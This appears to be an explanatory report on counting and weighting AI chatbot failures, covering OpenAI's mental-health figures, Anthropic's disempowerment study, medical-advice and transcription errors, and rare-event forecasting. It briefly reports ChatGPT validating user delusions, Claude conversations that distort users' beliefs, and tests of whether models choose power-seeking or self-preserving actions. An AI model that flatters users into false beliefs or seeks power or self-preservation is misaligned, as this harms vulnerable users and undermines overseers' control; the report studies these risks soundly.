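In OpenAI's test on difficult conversations involving psychosis and mania, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%. The company estimated a fall of 65% in real traffic. The test therefore overstated the improvement in ordinary use, and presumably the failure rate too.

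OpenAI also reported a 65% reduction in replies that fell short in real conversations about suicide, again without giving the starting rate. If 10% of these replies fell short before the update, 3.5% still do, and if 1% did, the rate is now 0.35%. Assuming for simplicity that each of 1.2 million people gets one reply a week, that is 42,000 failures a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second. OpenAI must have estimated the starting rate to calculate the reduction, so it could have published the number its critics most needed.

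Even that number would depend on who judged the replies. OpenAI judges replies against its own description of desired behaviour, and a reply can fall short of it in minor or grave ways. When the company asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate replies, they agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

A supporter of counts can still use the 1.2 million as a measure of how many people are exposed to possible failure. Each percentage point in the true failure rate represents about 12,000 people a week. OpenAI can therefore judge how much effort a small improvement is worth, even if outsiders cannot tell how many people it is failing now.

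### Comparison with the general population

Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chatbot. According to figures Newton cites from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Planning is less common. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults, or 3.7 million people, said they had made a suicide plan in the past year.

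ChatGPT's 0.15% is not directly comparable with the survey's 1.4%, because OpenAI measured a week and the survey covers a year. If each person's planning lasted only one week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, and ChatGPT's figure would be more than five times as high. If it lasted six weeks, the weekly share would be about 0.16%, close to ChatGPT's figure. The survey does not record how long planning lasts, so the comparison cannot show whether suicidal planning is more common among ChatGPT's users than among other people.

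The two figures also come from different populations and methods. The survey figure comes from American adults' own answers, while OpenAI inferred the mental state of its users worldwide from what they typed. Some people planning suicide will never mention it to a chatbot, and others may tell a chatbot what they would not tell an interviewer.

So we can't treat the 1.2 million as a count of people whom ChatGPT made suicidal. To find out whether it makes anyone worse, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and don't use it, or compare users before and after a change to the model. Newton made the same distinction in asking how much chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions.

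This objection narrows the case for counting but does not defeat it. A hospital does not cause most of the illnesses it treats, but its responsibilities grow with the number of patients. If more than a million people a week tell ChatGPT something that suggests they may be planning suicide, OpenAI has to decide how the system responds, whatever the cause of their distress.

Journalists have found far fewer people who were seriously harmed. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters learn only of cases that reach them through families, lawyers or the users themselves, so this count is a minimum. The true amount of harm remains very uncertain, given the gap between these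 documented crises and the 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### How false positives affect the count

OpenAI relies on automated detection to find these conversations among billions of messages, and any such system makes mistakes. Its accuracy has two measures. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and **specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

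Sensitivity of 99% and specificity of 99.9% would be excellent for a system that judges someone's mental state from text. Suppose such a system is applied to a million users, of whom 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania.

| | With signs | Without signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 693 | 999 | 1,692 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 998,301 | 998,308 |

Among one million users, the system misses only seven people with signs of the condition, yet 59% of those it flags have no signs. Unaffected people outnumber affected people by more than 1,400 to one, so wrongly flagging even one in 1,000 of them produces more false flags than correct ones. Across 800 million users, the system would flag about 1.35 million people, more than twice the 560,000 who have signs. For suicidal planning, which has a prevalence of 0.15%, about 40% of the flags would be wrong.

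OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. It did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its system, or say whether it had corrected its estimates for errors.

Epidemiologists have a standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

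true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 0.07%, or 560,000 people a week, was simply the share of users flagged. Specificity must then have been at least 99.93%, or the false alarms alone would have exceeded the total. With 99% sensitivity, lowering specificity from 100% to 99.95% would cut the estimate of true prevalence by more than two thirds, to about 0.02%, or 160,000 people. If the system raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true prevalence would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million people. OpenAI warned that, because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could greatly change its numbers.

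A rate calculated from the same flags has the same weakness. But readers may take "0.07%" as a rough sign that the condition is rare, while "560,000 people" sounds like an actual count.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced a study of a less acute and much more common problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment". They defined this as a person's beliefs becoming less accurate, their value judgements departing from what they really value, or their actions no longer matching their values.

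To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

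| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 48,000 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 17,000 |

Sharma and colleagues assumed 100 million conversations a day as a cautious illustration of how much people use a large chatbot. They calculated the 76,000 themselves, and the other two totals follow from their rates. They also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, which would be roughly 300,000 a day under the same assumption.

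These totals count conversations, and Anthropic says the pattern most often involves people who repeatedly seek Claude's guidance on personal and emotional decisions, so 76,000 conversations a day would involve fewer than 76,000 people. The totals also assume that other chatbots have similar users and behave similarly. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

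Rose's argument applies to the mild cases. A million conversations would include about 770 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and about 16,700 with mild potential. If a mild case were even one twentieth as likely as a severe one to lead to real harm, the mild cases would do slightly more harm in total. Their actual likelihood is probably well below that, since a mild case such as an uncorrected statistic usually has no consequences.

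When the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ones, over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. On a four-level scale, that is a loose standard for a rare category, because Opus could rate a conversation severe when a person would call it moderate and still be within one level. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If Opus had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. The first stage, however, led to undercounting, because Haiku discarded a little over 10% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or signs of vulnerability.

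A transcript can show the potential for harm but rarely shows whether harm occurred, because it rarely reveals what the user values or does next. Someone may ask Claude to write a difficult message to a relative, then read it and delete it. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes their understanding of an illness, so the potential for disempowerment is high, but a good doctor uses that position to help.

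Sharma and colleagues therefore searched separately for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. That is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and one in fifty of those with the same potential for distorted actions. At 100 million conversations a day, the overall rates would amount to 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day, respectively. Anthropic describes these signs as reasonable evidence but not confirmation. Sharma and colleagues think the rates are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

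User ratings would not reveal the problem either. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Those who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. A company that relied on complaints to count its failures would miss many of these cases.

In the same feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, and the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. If the rise is real, the number of affected conversations is growing both because people use chatbots more and because a larger share of conversations carry the risk.

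### Human reviewers and the size of the queue

The number of cases matters most directly to the people who review them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles possible threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI informs the police.

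In May 2026, OpenAI began to introduce a separate process for self-harm, which lets an adult name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to notify in a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), "a small team of specially trained people" reviews every case before a notification goes out and tries to finish in under an hour.

Whether a team can keep such a promise depends on how many cases arrive. Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty at all hours and each case takes one of them ten minutes. They can handle 120 cases an hour. If 110 arrive each hour, the team can keep up. If 130 arrive, the backlog grows by ten cases an hour, and after a week a new case waits 14 hours. A rise of less than a fifth in the number of cases turns a short delay into one that could be fatal, even if the share of users in danger has not changed.

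The team in this example could review fewer than 2% of the 1.2 million people a week whose conversations suggested suicidal planning. OpenAI does not need to review them all for this feature, because only some users will name a contact and only the most serious cases lead to a notification. Reviewing all of them for five minutes each would take about 2,500 full-time reviewers. False alarms would add to the workload. The imaginary detector for psychosis and mania described above would flag about 1.35 million people a week, and reviewers would spend more than half their time on users who had no signs of either.

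Reporting suggests that OpenAI's capacity has been far below this. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a period when the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

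Some cases also take far longer than ten minutes. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If a dozen people each spent an hour on such a case, a thousand similar cases would take 12,000 hours, or a week's work for 300 people.

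A company short of reviewers can hire more, or it can raise the threshold at which its system flags a conversation. A higher threshold shortens the queue without making any user safer, and it lowers the number of cases the company has to report. Counts of flags and referrals therefore depend as much on a company's thresholds and staffing as on the danger among its users.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the 200 referrals, or about 15 a week. The number might reflect more dangerous users, a greater willingness to call the police or a larger team. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the system flagged, how many of them a person reviewed, and how long the cases waited. OpenAI plans to begin publishing safety reports in early 2027.

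## The case for weighing errors by severity, including single grave failures

Error rates and error counts give every error equal weight. People who favour severity weighting want each error to count in proportion to the harm it could do, and many also want to consider separately any failure so grave that even one would be unacceptable.

### The expected-harm formula

The basic calculation multiplies four terms:

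expected harm = exposure × error rate × share of errors acted on × average harm of an error acted on

The first two terms give the error count. Multiplying by the share acted on removes the errors that have no effect because the reader spots them, ignores them or has no use for the answer. Multiplying by the average harm then gives the total harm in a unit such as days in hospital, money or years of life. Neither the error rate nor the error count measures harm.

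Suppose two systems are used equally often and have the same error rate, but one answers questions about dates and the other answers questions about drug doses.

| | Dates | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a month | 10 million | 10 million |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Error count | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of errors acted on | 5% | 40% |
| Average harm of an error acted on | 1 hour lost | 200 hours lost |
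| Expected harm a month | 5,000 hours | 8 million hours |

The dose system does 1,600 times as much harm as the date system. If the date system got every answer wrong, it would do only a sixteenth of the harm of the dose system, which is right 99% of the time.

The average harm has to cover only the errors people act on. If one chatbot did both jobs, the average harm across all its errors would be about 100 hours, but across the errors acted on it would be about 178, because people act on dose errors more often. Using the lower average would put the total at 4.5 million hours a month instead of 8 million. An analyst can avoid this mistake by calculating the harm for each kind of question separately and adding the results.

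An average can also depend on a few extreme cases. If 99 in 100 of the dose errors that people act on take an hour from someone's life and the other one takes 20,000 hours, a little over two years, the average is about 200 hours, nearly all of it from 1% of the errors. A tester who examined 50 of these errors would have a 60% chance of finding none of the grave ones, and so of estimating the average harm at one hour.

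### The NOHARM study of medical advice

In medicine, researchers have tried to measure severity directly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) introduced a test that grades medical advice by its potential for harm. The test starts from 100 real cases, ten from each of ten specialties, in which a doctor at Stanford Health Care wrote to a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details that could have identified the patients. Specialists then picked ten alterations to each case that should not change the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The original cases and their variants make up 1,100 tasks.

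To grade the answers, the researchers compiled a list of actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, good and bad, which the team merged into 4,249. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then independently rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | Harm if the advice gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The doctor should do this | Severe, moderate or mild harm from leaving it out |
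| 6, 5, 4 | Equivocal | None assigned |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Mild, moderate or severe harm from doing it |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it dropped one tier. A language model compared each system's written advice with the list, and its judgements agreed with the physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

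In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted dangerously to an infusion of a cancer drug and was due another in two weeks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, both gave fluent, plausible answers. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, while Gemini suggested giving the dose more slowly, with other drugs to dampen the reaction.

Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, did best. All the models did worse on the altered cases than on the originals, although the right advice was the same.

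More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than false statements, because an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. Many accuracy tests, including Oumi's test of AI Overviews, would also miss these errors.

Some of the omissions may reflect strict grading. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the task.

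The researchers also scored a hypothetical doctor who always did nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Compared with that baseline, the worst model reduced the potential for severe harm by about a third, and the best by more than nine tenths. Without this comparison, a reader might take the worst model's 24.6% to mean that patients would be better off with no advice.

The best scores are less precise than would be expected from 1,100 tasks, because a model that fails on a case tends to fail on its variants too. Based on the correlations Wu and colleagues report, the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. By the rule of three, a model with no severe errors on the test could still have a true severe-error rate of about 2% on cases like these.

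### What the study shows about ordinary health questions

Multiplying 2.9% or 24.6% by the number of people who ask chatbots about their health would not show how many are harmed. Wu and colleagues say that their scores are not rates of real-world clinical events. They define "potential harm" as the harm that could follow if a doctor treated the advice as complete and carried it out. In the expected-harm formula, this assumption sets the share of errors acted on at 100%, but a doctor who already planned to order a test that the advice omitted would still order it.

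The cases are also harder and more serious than most health questions, such as whether to take ibuprofen with food. Each had puzzled a doctor enough that the doctor consulted a specialist, and the researchers then selected the cases for clinical significance. Wu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to straightforward visits to a family doctor.

Other differences make ordinary questions riskier. The test cases included medical histories and laboratory results, and the researchers added details where necessary. A patient may not know which symptom to mention, and usually no doctor checks the chatbot's reply before the patient acts on it. The study therefore does not show whether severe errors are more or less common on ordinary questions than on the test cases.

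A smaller study comes closer to ordinary use. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four chatbots, and that physicians judged between 5% and 13% of the replies unsafe. Those models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and "unsafe" covers more than severe harm.

NOHARM gives firmer support to the more general point that a model can know a great deal of medicine and still give dangerous advice. Models had come close to the maximum score on older tests of medical knowledge, but some of them made severe errors in a fifth or more of NOHARM's cases.

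### Physicians with and without AI

The revised study also includes a randomised experiment with 101 American physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the cases. They could use the internet and medical references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the remaining two. The order varied between physicians so that practice or tiredness would not favour one condition.

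The researchers scored the plans with a severity-weighted F1 score. It combines precision (the share of recommended actions that were appropriate) with recall (the share of appropriate actions that the plan included). Mistakes with graver consequences count for more in both. Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it.

The gain was modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. Many barely used the AI system, sending an average of 1.8 messages in the cases where they sent any. In the chat records, the AI system proposed appropriate actions that the physicians then left out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and the AI system's advice.

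The experiment is good evidence that AI can improve a written plan on a difficult case. It did not follow any patients, so it can't show how many people would have avoided harm. A separate comparison of physicians who did and did not use AI found a larger gap, but it is weaker evidence because those who chose to use it may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

### Invented passages in transcripts and medical notes

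In speech recognition, a good average can hide a few serious errors. The standard measure, word error rate, gives every word the same weight, so dropping "um" counts as much as dropping "no" from "no allergies".

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's speech-recognition system, Whisper, in the spring of 2023 on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. Most transcripts were very accurate, but 187 of the 13,140 (1.4%) included phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In one recording, a speaker retelling a story says that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added a sentence about a blood-soaked stroller.

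The researchers also sorted the inventions by the harm they might do. They judged 38% of them, found in about 0.5% of all the recordings, to be explicitly harmful because they described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newscaster. The rest were mostly confusing or repetitive. Inventions were more common for people who paused for longer, so speakers with aphasia were at greater risk.

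The recordings were interviews, so the 1.4% is not an error rate for medical consultations. To find possible inventions, the researchers ran each recording twice and looked for differences, since invented text usually changed between runs. They would have missed any invention that came out the same both times.

The problem remains in newer versions of Whisper. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), Barański and colleagues found in 2025 that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. That test was designed to provoke the fault, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary recordings. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) says Whisper is still the default choice for transcription and that developers have trained other systems on its output, so its faults can spread. An invented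 sentence is also worse than an error message, because software that receives the transcript cannot detect the error.

Doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some scripted. They used AI models to search the 565 resulting notes for errors and to reject doubtful findings. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented patient identities and dates, which a scribe connected to patient records might avoid, the figure was 24.8%.

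One note recorded half the dose of paracetamol the doctor had specified. Another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Studies of medical notes disagree about how many errors are serious.

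- Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 errors, or 77%, as likely to change a clinical action or affect safety, but their process had already discarded most of the minor ones.
- *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences, in which 1.47% contained an invention and 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment.
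- *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined older GPT models' summaries of 100 emergency-department visits and found that individual errors had, on average, a low potential for harm.

These results are compatible if most errors are minor and a few are serious, because the share that looks serious then depends on which errors the researchers kept. Transcript accuracy is a poor guide to the serious ones. *Beyond WER* (2026) found that adding realistic noise to recordings of consultations could increase safety-relevant errors in the notes even where the transcripts changed only modestly.

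### The judgement in severity scales

The main objection to severity weighting is that somebody has to choose the weights. In NOHARM's F1 score, a moderate error counts as much as eight mild ones and a severe error as much as 24. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and picked one at which small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models, rather than deriving the weights from evidence about patients.

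Stable rankings are useful, but they do not show that the weights are correct. Suppose one system makes ten mild errors and one severe error, and another makes five moderate errors. If mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24, the first system scores 34 and the second 40, so the first looks safer. If the weight for moderate errors were 4, the second would score 20 and look much safer.

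Experts also disagree about individual errors. Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed in 95.5% of cases, but they counted any ratings within a range of three points as agreement. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 would count as agreement, although they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm. Agreement was 84% under a tighter standard that allowed one physician to differ by a single point. The rule that severe ratings must be unanimous guards against one alarmist rater, but an error that two physicians considered severe may count as moderate.

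AI graders disagree too. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had five language models grade the same 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, from factual mistakes to loss of privacy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strictest model's scores averaged 0.158, while those of the most lenient, which had also written the answers, averaged 0.072. Taking the median of the five scores limits the influence of any one model, but it would not correct a mistake that most of them share. The researchers set the weights for the seven kinds of harm using their own judgement, and recommend a formal study with clinicians and ethicists to check them.

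The threshold for counting something as an error can matter even more than the weights. Fox and colleagues had one AI model review the same possible errors under a strict instruction and then a lenient one. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error. The strict standard probably missed real problems, because a physician who reviewed nine of the rejected findings, without knowing they had been rejected, considered all nine genuine.

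Institutions also weight criteria when they buy AI systems, sometimes without much thought about harm. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose 20 approved suppliers of AI scribes. The accuracy of the medical notes made up 4% of a bidder's score, while a presence in Ontario made up 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a supplier could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

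In the province's tests, which used two simulated consultations, nine of the 20 scribes invented information and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Two consultations are too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to show that serious errors were common among the approved products.

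Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), replied that the tests covered scribes from 2024 and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Newer products may well be better. But review may not catch the errors, and Ontario's doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, rejected the Auditor General's advice to give accuracy and security more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

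A supporter of severity weighting can answer that every way of counting errors involves a choice of weights. A plain error count gives a wrong date and a wrong dose the same weight, which is harder to defend than weights of 1, 8 and 24. Facebook's prevalence figures likewise gave every rule-breaking view within a category the same weight. Publishers can also report mild, moderate and severe errors separately, so readers who dislike the weights can apply their own.

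Under the expected-harm formula, small harms to many people can add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. If a million people each lose an hour to a wrong answer, they lose 114 years between them, which by this formula is worse than the death of someone with 50 years left to live. Some people accept that conclusion, and others think that no number of wasted hours could be as bad as a death. Those who reject it need a limit on grave harms that applies no matter how many smaller harms are avoided.

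### When one failure is enough

For some failures, the number of users harmed by an average error hardly matters. If a model gave one person usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, its good record with everyone else would not make up for that failure. The relevant figure is the chance of at least one such failure across all the model's use, which grows with the number of queries even when the chance per query stays the same.

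Expected harm is an unreliable guide in these cases. Suppose a system's everyday errors cause 5,000 units of harm a year, and it also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster with 10 million units of harm. The disaster adds 10,000 units to the expected annual harm. If the true chance is ten times lower, it adds 1,000, and if it is ten times higher, it adds 100,000. An error in estimating one very small probability could therefore matter more than everything known about the system's everyday errors.

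Ordinary testing cannot measure such a probability. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that measuring an event with a probability of about one in 100,000 may take around a million sampled replies. Those replies would contain about ten examples, so the true rate could still be anywhere from half to nearly double the estimate. The same precision for a one-in-a-billion event would take ten billion replies.

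### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (February 2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. A language model can reply differently each time it receives the same query, so a query that gets a safe reply once may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. A single reply reveals little about that chance, but testers can estimate it by sampling many replies or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.

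The researchers estimate this failure probability, p, for every query in the test set. They then examine how quickly p rises among the queries where it is highest.

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where ln is the natural logarithm. A higher score means a higher risk.
2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
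3. Extend the line. In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest should score about as high as one query in n, so set S = 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution, in which the highest points fall close to a line.

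Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and that the riskiest query has a failure probability of 0.1%. For simplicity, the line in this example is based on those two points alone.

| How rare the query is | Failure probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
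| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

No query in the test was likely to fail, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries would have about a one in 50 chance of producing a dangerous reply. Jones and colleagues found that, because small probabilities add up over many queries, the chance of at least one failure across a deployment can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each kind of failure, made a forecast from a small part of them, and compared it with the rest. For misuse, meaning requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

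A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as a success if the truth were one in 100. Such a forecast is still useful, because a developer who tested 900 queries and saw no failures would otherwise have little idea whether the worst of the next 90,000 was nearly harmless or almost certain to fail. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. For safety, it is usually better for a forecast to be too high than too low.

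Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. The forecasts were fairly accurate there too. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

The experiments used versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, which date from 2024 and are far behind current models. The deployments were also small. The main test used 90,000 queries, while ChatGPT users sent about 200,000 times as many messages each week in mid-2025. The researchers expect the line to hold at larger scales, but they could not test this.

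### Few data and unrepresentative tests

A forecast based on the ten highest scores can change a great deal when one of them changes. If the riskiest query in the example above had a failure probability of 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would drop from 2.1% to about 0.6%. If the probability were 0.2%, the forecast would rise to 5.9%, about ten times as high as at 0.05%.

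The method also assumes that the test queries are drawn from the same mix as the real ones. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Real users change their behaviour as they learn what a model can do, and people who want to misuse a model adapt to its defences.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) illustrates this weakness with a model that is likely to fail on one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of that kind, but ten billion real prompts would include about 100. The line fitted to the test results would describe only the ordinary prompts, so extending it would not reveal the dangerous ones. A better formula would not help, because the test contains no information about them.

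They then tried the method on real user prompts that had been flagged as toxic, forecasting the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set. An offensive word is a minor failure, but the result shows that the method can underestimate risk even with real prompts and modest extrapolation.

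Other researchers have had better results under easier conditions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used estimates from part of a test set to predict the worst-case risk on the rest, and found the predictions reliable. Both parts came from the same collection of questions, so the study did not test the situation Schwarzer and Niekum worry about.

Several groups are trying to collect more examples of rare failures instead of extrapolating from common ones. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* concentrates computing effort on partly written replies that seem to be heading toward the failure, then corrects for that selection. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, and proposes evaluating estimation methods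 by the consequences of their errors. Underestimates can hide a real danger, while overestimates can cause false alarms and waste auditors' time. In February 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* described the field as still at a very early stage.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly forecast the model's worst failures from a small sample, compare the forecast with a larger sample, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. A safeguard stops the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In two artificial settings, a simulated grid with hidden traps and a game in which a model guards a password, the squared forecast error fell by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut the squared error by a factor of about three for the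 one small model in their main example.

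## How percentages and counts change people's judgement of risk

Journalists covering Oumi's test of AI Overviews could lead with the rate, 91% of answers correct, or the count, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The New York Times gave the rate first and then the count, in a passage that beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* reproduces. The Decoder's headline gave the rate as nine correct answers in ten, and Search Engine Land's headline included both: "90% accurate, yet millions of errors remain". Popular Science led with the count in *Google’s AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour*. Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026), which passed on a report from the technology site Ars Technica, had the harshest wording.

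Several Slashdot readers objected that a lie requires intent to deceive. Another argued that a person answering 100 hard questions with an ordinary search engine would get more than ten wrong. The Decoder similarly said that Oumi had not checked whether people would do better with ordinary search results.

Writers also chose different units of time. Chandler's headline gives 600 million inaccurate answers a day, which is roughly 225 billion a year, 26 million an hour or 430,000 a minute. Slashdot's summary gives hundreds of thousands of errors a minute in one sentence and tens of millions a day in another. These figures are inconsistent, since even 200,000 a minute would be 288 million a day.

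A reader could reasonably react differently to these headlines because they contain different information. "Nine in ten correct" leaves out how many people use the feature, and "millions wrong every hour" leaves out how many answers were right. Psychologists have tested whether wording alone changes judgement by comparing people's reactions to differently worded statements of the same risk, or by wording the worse of two options so that it looks better.

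### Ratio bias

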